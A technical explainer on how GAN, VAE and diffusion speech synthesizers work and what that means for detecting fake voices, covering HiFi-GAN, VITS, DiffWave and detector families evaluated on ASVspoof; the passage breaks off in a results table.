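# Diffusion, GAN and VAE speech synthesis, and what the difference means for detecting fake voices

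## How synthetic speech is made and how it is detected

Speech synthesis is the artificial production of the human voice. Its most common form is text-to-speech (TTS), which turns written text into spoken audio, often in a chosen person's voice. Voice conversion instead takes a recording of one speaker and makes it sound like another. Digital assistants and reading aids depend on speech synthesis, but criminals also use it. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, mention a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to criminals who faked the voice of its parent company's chief executive.

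Detectors of synthetic speech score an audio clip on how likely it is to be bona fide speech, meaning a real recording of a person. Some speech generators produce sound in a single run of a neural network. Others use diffusion, which starts from noise and refines it over many steps. Many people think this gradual refinement makes diffusion speech harder to detect.

### From text to sound

A microphone measures air pressure many thousands of times a second. The resulting list of numbers is the waveform, and the number of measurements per second is the sampling rate. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, gives 24,000 per second (24 kHz) as the standard for current speech generators, while much detection research uses 16 kHz audio. A waveform can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so converting a 24 kHz fake to 16 kHz before testing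 it removes everything between 8 and 12 kHz, including any traces the generator left there.

Waveforms are hard to model directly because five seconds of audio at 24 kHz contains 120,000 numbers, and two clips that sound the same can differ in nearly all of them. Most systems therefore use a mel spectrogram, which shows sound energy over time and frequency, as an intermediate step. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, measures the energy at each frequency in each frame, and sums it into a fixed number of bands, usually 80. The bands widen with frequency, roughly matching the ear's resolution. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds, a second of speech becomes 100 columns of 80 values. The conversion discards fine frequency detail, mostly at high frequencies, and phase, which is the point in its cycle that each frequency component has reached at a given moment.

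The usual TTS pipeline, as King lays it out, has three stages:

- A front-end cleans up the text. It expands "£1.99" to "one pound ninety nine", and in some systems it also works out the pronunciation.
- An acoustic model turns the result into a mel spectrogram. This stage settles how long each sound lasts and where the pitch rises, and it needs recordings paired with transcripts to learn from. Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 are well-known examples.
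- A vocoder turns the mel spectrogram into a waveform. It can learn from speech alone, without transcripts. HiFi-GAN is a popular one.

At 24 kHz and 100 frames a second, the vocoder must produce 240 audio samples for every spectrogram frame, a step called upsampling, and it must supply the phase that the spectrogram lacks. Most vocoders can turn a spectrogram of natural speech into a waveform that ordinary listeners cannot tell from the original. But an acoustic model's spectrograms deviate from natural ones, and King concludes that all synthetic waveforms contain artifacts, audible or not. An artifact here is a measurable regularity in generated audio that real recordings lack.

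Two other designs separate the stages less clearly. End-to-end systems such as VITS are trained as a single network that turns text into a waveform. King considers the label misleading because these systems contain parts that correspond to the stages of the pipeline, and nearly all of them still need cleaned-up text. The other design replaces the mel spectrogram with the output of a neural codec, a type of compression program. The codec's encoder converts a waveform into a short sequence of discrete codes, or tokens, and its decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. In VALL-E, a language model of the kind that writes text predicts the tokens from the words to be spoken and a few seconds of the target voice, and a codec's decoder turns them into sound. King describes this combination as the most important current approach.

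Every design ends with a network that outputs the audio samples. This network can be called a "waveform decoder", whether it is a vocoder, the last part of an end-to-end system or the decoder of a codec.

GAN, VAE and diffusion are ways of training and running a network, which can fill more than one of the slots above. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce output that a second network can't distinguish from real data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to reconstruct data through a random hidden code. Both generate output in one pass. A diffusion model removes noise step by step, and flow matching is a related method that usually needs fewer steps. King observes that diffusion and flow models are always one component of a larger speech system, so the label "diffusion TTS" doesn't specify which stage does the denoising.

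### Three families of detector

Nearly every detector extracts features from the audio and then classifies them. The main families of detectors differ in the extraction step.

The oldest family uses spectral features that engineers designed by hand. The standard example is the linear frequency cepstral coefficient (LFCC), and Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, give a full recipe. Their program takes 20-millisecond frames, one every 10 milliseconds, and sums the energy of each in 20 evenly spaced bands. It takes logarithms and applies a cosine transform, which yields 20 coefficients describing the shape of the spectrum. Adding how fast each coefficient changes, and how fast that change itself changes, makes 60 numbers per frame. Even spacing matters here, since mel bands would smear together exactly the high frequencies that the ear cares least about. The classifier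 consists of two Gaussian mixture models, each of which describes a cloud of data points as a sum of 512 bell-shaped clusters. One is fitted to real speech and one to fakes, and the score of a clip *x* is

log *p*(*x* | real) − log *p*(*x* | fake).

A second family of detectors feeds the waveform straight into a neural network instead of using hand-made features. RawNet2, originally a network for recognizing speakers, passes the samples through a bank of band-pass filters and then a stack of convolutional layers. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) builds on RawNet2. It takes 64,600 samples, about four seconds at 16 kHz, and treats the output of 70 filters as an image. From this image it builds two graphs, one with nodes for frequency regions and the other with nodes for moments in time. Learned attention weights connect every node to every other across both graphs, so an oddity in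 one frequency band can count for more when it coincides with an oddity at one moment. Two parallel branches, meant to learn different groups of artifacts, process the combined graph, and the network keeps the larger of their values at each position.

The third family of detectors starts from a self-supervised speech encoder such as wav2vec 2.0 or its multilingual relative XLS-R. These large networks learn from untranscribed recordings, for example by predicting hidden stretches of speech. This first stage of training uses only real speech, assuming the collection contains no fakes. Researchers then attach a classifier and train it, often together with the encoder, on labelled real and fake clips.

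That classifier is often AASIST without its original waveform front-end. *SpAArSIST* (2026) describes AASIST this way, as a back-end on top of a pretrained encoder. *Augmentation through Laundering Attacks for Audio Spoof Detection* (2024) describes the version used as a baseline in the ASVspoof 5 challenge, which has a RawNet2-based encoder. Results for "AASIST" can therefore come from two rather different detectors.

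Self-supervised encoders lowered error rates after 2021, but King suspects that training them further on known fakes can make them less accurate on fakes from synthesis systems not represented in the training data. King thinks older, hand-made features have less of this problem because their designers never fitted them to any particular kind of fake.

### Equal error rate

A detector scores each clip, and someone has to choose the threshold that separates real from fake. If clips below the threshold count as fake, raising it catches more fakes but also flags more real recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misjudges the same share of real and fake clips. If a detector tested on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake clips misjudges 50 of each at some threshold, its EER is 5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

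An EER can exceed 50%, which means that the scores rank real and fake the wrong way round. At an EER of 70%, the balanced threshold lets through 700 of the 1,000 fakes and flags 700 of the 1,000 real clips. Swapping the verdicts would give an EER of 30%, so the detector does pick up a difference between the two groups. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in speaker verification, the task of checking a claimed identity by voice. One TTS system, which joins snippets of recorded speech, raised the EER of their verification program to 64.52% because its fakes matched the target speakers better than the speakers' own recordings did.

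*Two Views, One Truth* (2025) calls the EER the standard metric in the field. It slightly overstates how well a detector would perform in use, because the balanced threshold is set using the labelled test clips, while a detector in use must have its threshold fixed beforehand.

### The dataset behind many of the tests

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges, begun in 2015, for detecting speech meant to deceive speaker verification. Its 2019 edition has a part called logical access (LA), in which the fakes go to the detector as digital files and not through a loudspeaker. The real speech comes from 107 English speakers. Wang and colleagues give these figures for its three portions:

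| Portion | Real clips | Fake clips | Fake systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| Development | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13, of which 11 are new |

The split was designed to test detectors on unseen generators. The LFCC baseline had an EER of 2.71% on the development portion, where all the generators had also appeared in its training data, and 8.09% on the evaluation portion. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that the submissions of all 62 teams they cover beat both official baselines. AASIST later reached 0.83%, the best of three training runs that differed only in their random starting point and averaged 1.13%. Jung and colleagues saw an earlier system's EER vary between 1.19% and 2.06% for the same reason, so small gaps between detectors on this dataset mean little.

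Error rates also vary widely between generators, which pooled figures don't show. Two of the evaluation systems, A10 and A11, share an acoustic model and differ only in how they make the waveform. A10 uses WaveRNN, a neural vocoder that generates audio one sample at a time. A11 uses Griffin-Lim, an old signal-processing method for estimating the missing phase. The LFCC baseline had an EER of 18.97% on A10 and 0.12% on A11.

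Researchers still train detectors on ASVspoof 2019 LA; *Two Views, One Truth* used it for most of its models in 2025. The dataset's fakes come from 17 distinct systems, none of which uses diffusion, which was applied to speech synthesis only later. None has a GAN vocoder either. The one GAN is a filter that cleans up the output of a conventional vocoder, and it appears only in the evaluation portion. Four systems use VAEs, but only to predict or convert acoustic features, and other methods generate the waveform. A detector trained on this dataset alone has therefore had no examples of HiFi-GAN or diffusion speech to learn from. If it does badly on diffusion speech, that lack of examples is an obvious possible reason.

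King cites work showing that the dataset's real clips tend to have longer silences at the start and end than its fakes, so a network could learn to tell them apart by the silences rather than by any trace of synthesis.

### The argument about diffusion

Sun and colleagues write that TTS based on diffusion, or on codecs with language models, narrows the acoustic gap to human speech and makes low-level artifacts less salient. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*, ran 17 generators against eight detectors and concluded that those built on neural codecs and flow matching consistently evade even the top detectors. Behind remarks like these lies an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

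1. Detectors rely on artifacts of one-pass synthesis.
2. Diffusion speech lacks those artifacts.
3. Iterative refinement leaves no equally usable artifacts of its own.
4. So detectors fail on diffusion speech because it is diffusion speech.

The first premise has some support from King, who thinks current detectors rely too much on artifacts of the waveform generator. But King also holds that *every* waveform generator leaves such artifacts, which is hard to reconcile with the third premise. The survey by Sun and colleagues also gives the argument mixed support, since it lists two diffusion vocoders, WaveGrad and DiffWave, among the decoders that tend to leave faint but systematic traces. The conclusion is a causal claim, so a high error rate on diffusion speech is not enough to establish it. The same detector must also do clearly better on one-pass speech that is just as new to it.

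## Speech in one pass: GANs and VAEs

One-pass synthesis is fast, but each input has many valid outputs. A person can say the same sentence quickly or slowly, at a higher or lower pitch, and many different waveforms share one mel spectrogram. A network with a single output per input can produce only one of them, and the simplest training methods tend to make it produce a blend of them all.

### The average that never occurs

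Suppose a network has to predict one number, and for a given input the training data contain +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Training on squared error adjusts the network until its average squared distance from the data is as small as possible. If the output is *c*, that average is

½(1 − *c*)² + ½(−1 − *c*)² = 1 + *c*²,

which is smallest at *c* = 0. So the network outputs 0, a value that never occurs in the data. Answering +1 would be exactly right half the time, but each miss would cost 4, for an average of 2, twice the cost of answering 0.

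Absolute error doesn't solve this. Its average is exactly 1 for every output between −1 and +1, so training doesn't favor either real value over 0. Researchers in video prediction ran into the problem early, because uncertainty about pixel values blurs the predicted image. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (2020) gives the same argument for a pixel with two equally likely values, and *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) added an adversarial loss to reduce the blur.

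In speech, the blur is called over-smoothing. The spectrogram loses its fine structure and the voice sounds muffled. In *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022) used about 24 hours of recordings of one speaker to plot how individual mel-spectrogram values vary when the speaker makes the same speech sound. The distributions had several peaks, especially in the high-frequency bands, so a network that predicts the middle of the distribution will often predict a value the speaker never produces.

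They then trained several acoustic models on that voice, starting from FastSpeech with absolute error as its loss. To measure sharpness, they used the variance of the Laplacian, which responds to abrupt changes between neighboring values and which other researchers had used to focus microscopes. They collected mean opinion scores (MOS), listeners' average rating of naturalness from 1 to 5.

| Source of the mel spectrogram | Sharpness | MOS |
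| --- | --- | --- |
| Real speech, passed through the same vocoder | 0.367 | 3.90 |
| FastSpeech, absolute error | 0.072 | 3.64 |
| FastSpeech 2 (pitch and energy as extra inputs) | 0.184 | 3.83 |
| FastSpeech, mixture loss | 0.296 | 3.72 |
| FastSpeech, normalizing flow | 0.310 | 3.78 |
| FastSpeech, GAN | 0.326 | 3.76 |

The baseline has a fifth of the sharpness of real speech. Ren and colleagues attribute over-smoothing to a gap between the complexity of the data and what the training method can represent. The gap can be narrowed by simplifying the data or by using a method that can represent more. FastSpeech 2 simplifies the data, because fewer outputs are correct once the pitch is given. The mixture loss lets the network predict several peaks for each value, and the GAN and the flow make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Combining FastSpeech 2 with a GAN raised sharpness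 to 0.341.

Sharpness doesn't match listener ratings very well, though. FastSpeech 2's output is much blurrier than the GAN version's and scored slightly higher, but the margins of error (just under 0.1) are too wide to rank them. The vocoder also lowered ratings about as much as the over-smoothing did. The original recordings scored 4.18. Passing real spectrograms through the vocoder lowered the score by 0.28 points, and replacing them with the baseline's spectrograms lowered it by another 0.26.

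### HiFi-GAN, step by step

Vocoders also have a version of the averaging problem. Multiplying every sample of a recording by −1 doesn't change how it sounds. It doesn't change the mel spectrogram either, because the spectrogram holds only energies. If a vocoder were trained on squared error between waveforms, with both versions in its data, it would output their average, which is silence. Real training sets aren't built like this, but the spectrogram does leave the phase almost entirely undetermined for the noisy parts of speech, such as an "s".

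Kong, Kim and Bae (2020), in *HiFi-GAN*, introduced the GAN vocoder whose structure many later waveform decoders copy. Its input is a mel spectrogram with 80 bands. The audio has 22,050 samples per second and there is one frame for every 256 samples, or about 86 frames per second. In V1, the version with the best sound, four layers close the gap between frames and samples:

| Layer | Upsampling factor | Filter length | Time steps per second afterwards |
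| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input frames | | | 86 |
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 689 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 5,513 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 11,025 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 22,050 |

The factors multiply to 256. Each of these layers is a transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between its input values and slides a learned filter over the result to fill the gaps. The first layer places the input values 8 positions apart and uses a filter 16 positions long, so two copies of the filter overlap at every position. This regular layout can leave periodic artifacts in the sound.

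After each upsampling layer, three stacks of ordinary convolutions process the signal in parallel, with filters of 3, 7 and 11 values. The network adds their outputs, so it can model short and long patterns at the same time. The generator has about 14 million parameters and, on one NVIDIA V100 processor, produced audio 168 times faster than real time. It receives no random input, so a given spectrogram always yields the same waveform.

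Training uses eight small networks as discriminators, which the finished vocoder doesn't need. Five form the multi-period discriminator. Each processes samples a fixed distance *p* apart, with *p* = 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11, by folding the waveform into a grid *p* columns wide and running its filters only down the columns. Kong and colleagues reasoned that speech is made of waves with many periods, so these discriminators should be good at detecting errors in periodic patterns. The other three form the multi-scale discriminator, which receives the raw waveform and two smoothed copies, one averaged over 2 samples and the other over 4.

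HiFi-GAN's multi-period discriminator matters most. In listening tests on a smaller version of the model, removing it lowered the MOS from 4.10 to 2.28, while removing the multi-scale discriminator lowered it to 3.74.

The generator's training loss has three terms:

- **Adversarial loss, weight 1.** Training pushes the discriminator's output *D* toward 1 for real audio and toward 0 for generated audio. The generator's loss is (*D* − 1)² on its own output, so it falls as the discriminator's rating rises.
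- **Feature-matching loss, weight 2.** This is the absolute difference between the discriminator's internal values for a generated clip and for the real clip with the same mel spectrogram, averaged within each layer and added up over the layers.
- **Mel loss, weight 45.** This is the absolute difference between the mel spectrograms of those two clips.

The weights alone don't show how much each loss term contributes, because the raw terms differ in size, and the adversarial and feature-matching terms are sums over all the discriminators. The mel loss, with a weight of 45, doesn't necessarily dominate. Without it, the MOS of the smaller version fell from 4.10 to 3.25.

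The discriminators receive only audio, without the spectrogram it should match, so a perfectly natural recording of the wrong sentence would satisfy the adversarial loss. The mel and feature-matching losses tie the output to the right sound. But the mel loss is an absolute error, so it has the weakness described above. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural vocoders trained to match spectral magnitudes can blur speech for the same reason acoustic models do. In HiFi-GAN, the adversarial loss has to counteract this blurring.

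### What the adversarial loss achieves and what it leaves open

The example with +1 and −1 shows how it does so. For any value, the best possible discriminator outputs the fraction of examples with that value that are real. If the generator always outputs 0, no real data has that value, so *D* is 0 and the generator's loss is 1. If it always outputs +1, there is one real example with that value for every two generated ones, so *D* is ⅓ and the loss is 0.44. The average was the best answer under squared error, but here it gives the highest possible loss.

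A generator that outputs +1 and −1 equally often does better still, with *D* at ½ and a loss of 0.25. In principle, adversarial training therefore rewards variety. But HiFi-GAN takes no random input, so it always produces the same output for a given input. Even GANs with random input often produce only a few kinds of output, a failure called mode collapse, because real training alternates between two imperfect networks and never reaches the ideal discriminator in the example. The loss of variety hardly matters for a vocoder, since most of the alternatives sound alike, but it matters more for an acoustic model, where the alternatives include different rhythms and intonations.

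The training also controls phase only loosely. The mel loss doesn't measure it. The discriminators receive the waveform, so grossly unnatural phase raises the adversarial loss, but any phase that passes for natural is good enough. Siuzdak (2023), in *Vocos*, notes that phase is hard to model partly because it wraps around. An angle just below 180 degrees is nearly the same as one just above −180, though the numbers are far apart. Researchers haven't settled how much listeners notice phase errors.

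The mel spectrogram is coarsest at high frequencies, so it constrains fine detail there even less. *BigVGAN* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) adds that the spectrograms used to train vocoders conventionally stop at 8 kHz to make the task easier, which leaves the generator to fill in everything above that. Two of HiFi-GAN's discriminators receive averaged audio, and averaging weakens high frequencies. Kong and colleagues showed the effect by training a toy generator to copy a simple curve using only discriminators that received averaged input. The copy was noisy, but after averaging it looked much like the original.

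A GAN vocoder does not automatically repair a bad spectrogram. When Kong and colleagues gave spectrograms from the acoustic model Tacotron 2 to V1, the resulting speech scored 3.91, against 4.23 for real speech. The waveforms matched the spectrograms closely, so the flaws had come from Tacotron 2. Further training on Tacotron 2's output made V1 follow the spectrograms less closely and raised its score to 4.18.

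### The VAE and its blur

A variational autoencoder also consists of two networks, but they cooperate. The encoder turns a data point *x* into a distribution over codes *z*, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The decoder takes a random draw from that distribution and reconstructs *x*. Training maximizes

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

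The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder assigns a high probability to the original data point, on average over the encoder's random draws. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution *q* for this data point is from a fixed distribution *p*(*z*), the prior. This penalty is necessary because the system has no input to encode when it generates something new. It instead decodes a code drawn from the prior, which only works if the decoder was trained on similar codes. The whole expression is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*), the log-probability that the model gives the data.

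A plain VAE produces blurry output because the KL term penalizes putting information into the code, and the decoder averages over everything the code leaves out. It averages because the reconstruction term amounts to a squared error when the decoder's output distribution is a bell curve.

Suppose again that the number is +1 or −1, and that the decoder's bell curve has a variance of 1, so the reconstruction loss is half the squared error. If the code carries no information about the sign, the decoder outputs 0 and the loss is ½. If the code does carry the sign, the reconstruction is perfect, but the KL penalty rises by at least log 2, or about 0.69. Leaving the sign out gives the lower total loss, so the VAE outputs 0. If the values were +2 and −2, leaving the sign out would give a loss of 2, and encoding it would give a lower total. A VAE therefore keeps large differences and averages out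 small ones, including much of the fine texture of speech.

### VITS: a VAE with a GAN inside

The best-known VAE in speech synthesis avoids most of this blur by not being a plain VAE. Kim, Kong and Son (2021), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech*, introduced VITS, and two of them had also written the HiFi-GAN paper. VITS is a *conditional* VAE, meaning that its prior depends on an input, in this case the text. During training it works as follows:

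1. An encoder takes the spectrogram of a real recording and outputs a mean and a spread for 192 numbers per frame. A random draw from these gives the code *z*.
2. A decoder turns a random stretch of 32 frames of *z* into 8,192 audio samples. This decoder is essentially the HiFi-GAN V1 generator, with *z* in place of the mel spectrogram.
3. A text encoder predicts a mean and a spread for each speech sound in the sentence. Nobody has labeled which frames belong to which sound, so a search procedure finds the best match that keeps the sounds in order.
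4. A normalizing flow connects the text encoder's simple prediction to the distribution of *z*, and the KL term measures the mismatch.

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible steps. Run in one direction, it turns a complicated distribution into a simple bell curve, and in the other direction it turns draws from the bell curve into realistic codes. If *f* is the flow and *c* the text matched to frames, the prior is

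*p*(*z* | *c*) = *N*(*f*(*z*); *μ*(*c*), *σ*(*c*)) · |det ∂*f*/∂*z*|.

*N* is the bell curve that the text encoder predicts. The determinant corrects for any stretching of space by the flow. In VITS it always equals 1, which simplifies the calculation.

To generate speech, VITS draws a duration for each sound, draws a point from the text encoder's bell curves for every frame, runs the flow backwards to get *z*, and decodes *z* into audio. It doesn't use the recording's encoder or the discriminators for this. The process takes a single pass and runs about 67 times faster than real time on a V100.

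The VITS training loss has five terms. They are a KL divergence, a duration-prediction loss, and the mel, adversarial and feature-matching losses also used to train HiFi-GAN. The mel loss, which is the absolute error between mel spectrograms, serves as the VAE's reconstruction term. The "VAE" label therefore describes how VITS gets from text to a code, while the part that produces the audio is a GAN in both structure and training. A detector trained on VITS speech is trained on the output of a HiFi-GAN generator.

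On the single-speaker dataset, VITS scored 4.43, against 4.46 for real speech and 4.32 for the best two-stage system in the comparison, an acoustic model with a fine-tuned HiFi-GAN. In direct comparisons, raters still slightly preferred the real recordings. Removing the flow lowered the score from 4.50 to 2.98 in a shorter training run, so a GAN decoder can't produce natural speech from codes drawn from too simple a prior. Kim and colleagues did not test a version without discriminators, so their results don't show how much adversarial training contributes.

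VITS also restores some of the variety that a generator without random input lacks. Across 100 renditions of the sentence "How much variation is there?", its clips varied in length about as much as Tacotron 2's, while another one-pass model produced the same length every time. Kim and colleagues reduced the variety slightly by shrinking the spread of the prior to two thirds before drawing from it.

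If adversarial training worked perfectly, VITS and HiFi-GAN speech would show no over-smoothing. Negroni and colleagues tested for it by training a small classifier to tell real recordings from artificially smoothed copies. The classifier's score is a log-likelihood ratio, with 0 as neutral. On the ASVspoof 5 dataset, which includes VITS and several systems with HiFi-GAN, fakes averaged 0.15 and real speech −0.16. The difference is consistent but faint, since 0.15 means odds of only about 1.2 to 1. On SpoofCeleb, a collection of speech recorded outside the studio, real speech scored higher than fakes, averaging 0.31 against 0.24. A similar classifier for damaged phase scored fakes higher than real speech on both datasets, though by a small margin on SpoofCeleb. Over-smoothing may well persist in these systems, but ordinary recording conditions can apparently produce something that looks the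 same.

### GAN decoders in 2025 and 2026

HiFi-GAN is still in use. It generates the waveform in four of the TTS systems that Mao and colleagues tested in 2025, and two of those four use diffusion or flow matching to generate the spectrogram. More recent systems often use a successor to HiFi-GAN.

BigVGAN keeps the transposed convolutions but spreads the 256-fold upsampling over six layers and grows to 112 million parameters. Its main addition is an activation function called Snake, *x* + sin²(*αx*)/*α*, where the network learns *α*. The sine gives the generator a built-in source of periodic patterns. Snake can also create frequencies too high for the sampling rate, so a filter removes them after each use. Lee and colleagues trained BigVGAN on spectrograms that reach 12 kHz and replaced the multi-scale discriminator with one that examines spectrograms at several resolutions. At HiFi-GAN's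 learning rate, training a model this large collapsed, with the discriminators' losses dropping to zero within a few thousand steps. They prevented this by halving the rate and capping the size of the updates.

Vocos doesn't use transposed convolutions, the layers that cause HiFi-GAN's periodic artifacts. Its network works at the frame rate throughout and predicts a magnitude *M* and an angle *p* for every frequency in each frame. It combines them as *M*(cos *p* + *i* sin *p*), which avoids the wrapping problem because sine and cosine repeat after a full turn. A fixed inverse Fourier transform then produces the samples. Vocos is still a one-pass GAN with similar discriminators, and Siuzdak found no significant difference between it and BigVGAN in listening tests (3.62 against 3.64). It ran more than ten times faster than vocoders that upsample step by step.

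*Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Pupu-Vocoder, which stays closer to BigVGAN but replaces the transposed convolutions with standard resampling filters. Pupu-Vocoder beat existing vocoders on singing and music but only matched them on speech. Gu and colleagues also describe the decoders of neural codecs as vocoder-like. Many of these decoders are trained as GANs, so codec-based systems usually end in a one-pass GAN too.

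*MelShield* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) names GAN and diffusion vocoders as the dominant types in modern TTS. One GAN vocoder, BigVGAN, is used in quite different designs. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) uses it for emotional voice conversion, with speech tokens, a pitch curve and descriptions of the speaker and emotion as input. *IndexTTS* (2025) skips the spectrogram and uses the second version of BigVGAN to convert a language model's internal values directly into 24 kHz audio. According to *Faster IndexTTS-2* (2026), its successor, IndexTTS-2, returns to spectrograms, which it generates with flow matching and converts to audio with BigVGAN.

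## Speech by repeated denoising: diffusion and flow matching

Diffusion models learn from squared error, the same loss that leads a one-pass network to output 0 when the data are +1 and −1. They avoid most of the resulting blur by generating speech in many steps. The network learns to remove some of the noise from a noisy signal, and running it repeatedly can turn pure noise into speech.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

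The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who used it to generate images. Call a clean data point *x*₀. In speech, this could be all the samples of a recording or all the values of its mel spectrogram. The forward process adds a little noise to it *T* times:

*x*ₜ = √(1 − *β*ₜ) · *x*ₜ₋₁ + √*β*ₜ · *e*ₜ.

Here *t* counts the steps, *e*ₜ is fresh noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and *β*ₜ is a small number that sets how much noise step *t* adds. The first square root shrinks the signal slightly so that the total power doesn't grow. This process involves no learning. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and let *β*ₜ rise from 0.0001 to 0.02.

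The program doesn't have to go through the steps one by one, because independent bell-curve noises add up to bell-curve noise. After two steps the accumulated noise has a variance of (1 − *β*₂)*β*₁ + *β*₂, which equals 1 − (1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂). The pattern continues, so

*x*ₜ = √*a*ₜ · *x*₀ + √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *e*, with *a*ₜ = (1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂)···(1 − *β*ₜ),

where *e* is a single draw of noise. If the data have an average power of 1, *a*ₜ is the share of the power in *x*ₜ that still comes from the signal. With the values above it falls from 0.9999 after the first step to about 0.00004 after the last.

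The network receives *x*ₜ and the step number *t*, and it learns to output the noise. Its loss is

E[‖*e* − *ê*(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²],

where *ê* is the network's output, the double bars with the square add up the squared differences over all values, and E averages over recordings, steps and noise draws. One training example takes a clip, a random step, a random draw of noise and one run of the network. The loss comes from the same kind of lower bound on the log-probability of the data that VAEs use, with a fixed noising process in place of the learned encoder. The bound gives each step its own weight, but Ho and colleagues got better images when they dropped the weights.

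To generate something, a program draws pure noise *x*_T and applies the reverse update for *t* = *T*, *T* − 1 and so on down to 1:

*x*ₜ₋₁ = (*x*ₜ − *β*ₜ/√(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ê*(*x*ₜ, *t*)) / √(1 − *β*ₜ) + *σ*ₜ*z*.

This step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, scales the result back up, and adds a little fresh noise *z*, whose size *σ*ₜ can be √*β*ₜ. The last step leaves out *z*. The earlier steps include it because many slightly cleaner signals could have led to the same *x*ₜ, and the fresh noise determines which one is chosen.

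*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes the update in an equivalent way that is easier to picture. Solving the formula for *x*ₜ turns any estimate of the noise into an estimate of the clean signal:

*x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *a*ₜ) · *ê*) / √*a*ₜ.

The update then draws a slightly less noisy signal that fits both *x̂*₀ and *x*ₜ. Each step therefore produces a complete estimate of the finished speech, but the program moves only a short way towards it before running the network again.

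### From an average to a choice

The estimate *x̂*₀ suffers from the averaging problem because the estimate that minimizes squared error is the average of all clean signals that could have produced *x*ₜ, weighted by how probable they are.

Take the data that are +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Noisy versions of +1 form a bell curve around √*a*ₜ with variance 1 − *a*ₜ, and noisy versions of −1 form its mirror image. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other gives odds of exp(2√*a*ₜ · *x*ₜ/(1 − *a*ₜ)) to 1 in favor of +1. The average is then

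*x̂*₀ = tanh(√*a*ₜ · *x*ₜ / (1 − *a*ₜ)),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through 0.

Suppose *x*ₜ is 0.3. Early in generation, when *a*ₜ is 0.1, the best estimate is about 0.10, because the odds are only 55 to 45 in favor of +1. Late in generation, when *a*ₜ is 0.9, the best estimate is 0.99, because so little noise remains that −1 is very unlikely to have produced 0.3.

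At the start, *a*ₜ is almost 0 and so is the estimate. If the program output *x̂*₀ at this point, the result would be as blurred as that of a one-pass network trained on squared error. Instead, it takes a small step and runs the network again at a slightly lower noise level. Chance differences in the noise push the next estimates to one side of 0, the shift grows over later steps, and the output ends up close to +1 or −1, each in half of all runs.

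A GAN or a VAE produces its output in one run, while a diffusion model settles on its output over many steps. By the late steps, so few alternatives remain that averaging them does little harm. When Ho and colleagues displayed *x̂*₀ at successive stages of generating an image, large shapes appeared early and details last.

All this holds only for a perfect denoiser and small steps. A trained network makes errors at every noise level, and larger steps rely on estimates that are still partly averages.

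### Denoising a waveform: DiffWave and WaveGrad

Two teams independently built diffusion vocoders in 2020. *DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) and *WaveGrad* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) both treat the waveform itself as *x*₀ and give the network a mel spectrogram as an extra input. Each denoising step processes all the samples of the clip at once. (DiffWave's first author is not the Kong of HiFi-GAN.)

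DiffWave's network is a stack of 30 convolutional layers. Each layer's filters combine three values at a time, which are adjacent in the first layer. The spacing between them doubles from layer to layer until it reaches 512 samples, and then the cycle starts again. Within one denoising step, each output value depends on 6,139 input samples, or about 0.28 seconds of audio. Repeated steps extend this range because each step works on the output of the one before. The smaller version of DiffWave has 2.64 million parameters, compared with HiFi-GAN's 14 million, and uses the same parameters at every step. Each layer also receives a numerical code for *t*, because the right output depends on the noise level.

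The spectrogram has one frame for every 256 audio samples, so DiffWave stretches it with two transposed convolutions, each with an upsampling factor of 16 and a filter 32 positions long in time. Transposed convolutions can cause periodic artifacts in HiFi-GAN, and in both models two copies of the filter overlap at every position. But HiFi-GAN uses these layers to upsample the signal that becomes the audio, whereas DiffWave uses them only on the spectrogram, its conditioning input, and keeps the noisy waveform at the full sampling rate throughout.

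WaveGrad upsamples by repeating the nearest value and then applying ordinary convolutions, rather than using transposed convolutions. Five of these steps, by factors of 5, 5, 3, 2 and 2, turn 80 frames per second into 24,000 samples per second. Chen and colleagues adapted the blocks from the generator of GAN-TTS. The spectrogram follows the main path through them to the output, and scales and shifts computed from the noisy waveform adjust the values along the way. The training method therefore doesn't determine which layers a vocoder uses. WaveGrad's structure comes from a GAN, but it doesn't upsample the way GAN vocoders typically do, while the other diffusion vocoder does.

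The two teams tested various numbers of sampling steps. The speeds are for an NVIDIA V100 processor.

| Vocoder | Sampling steps | Times faster than real time | MOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffWave, small | 40 | 1.1 | 4.35 |
| DiffWave, small | 20 | 2.1 | 4.31 |
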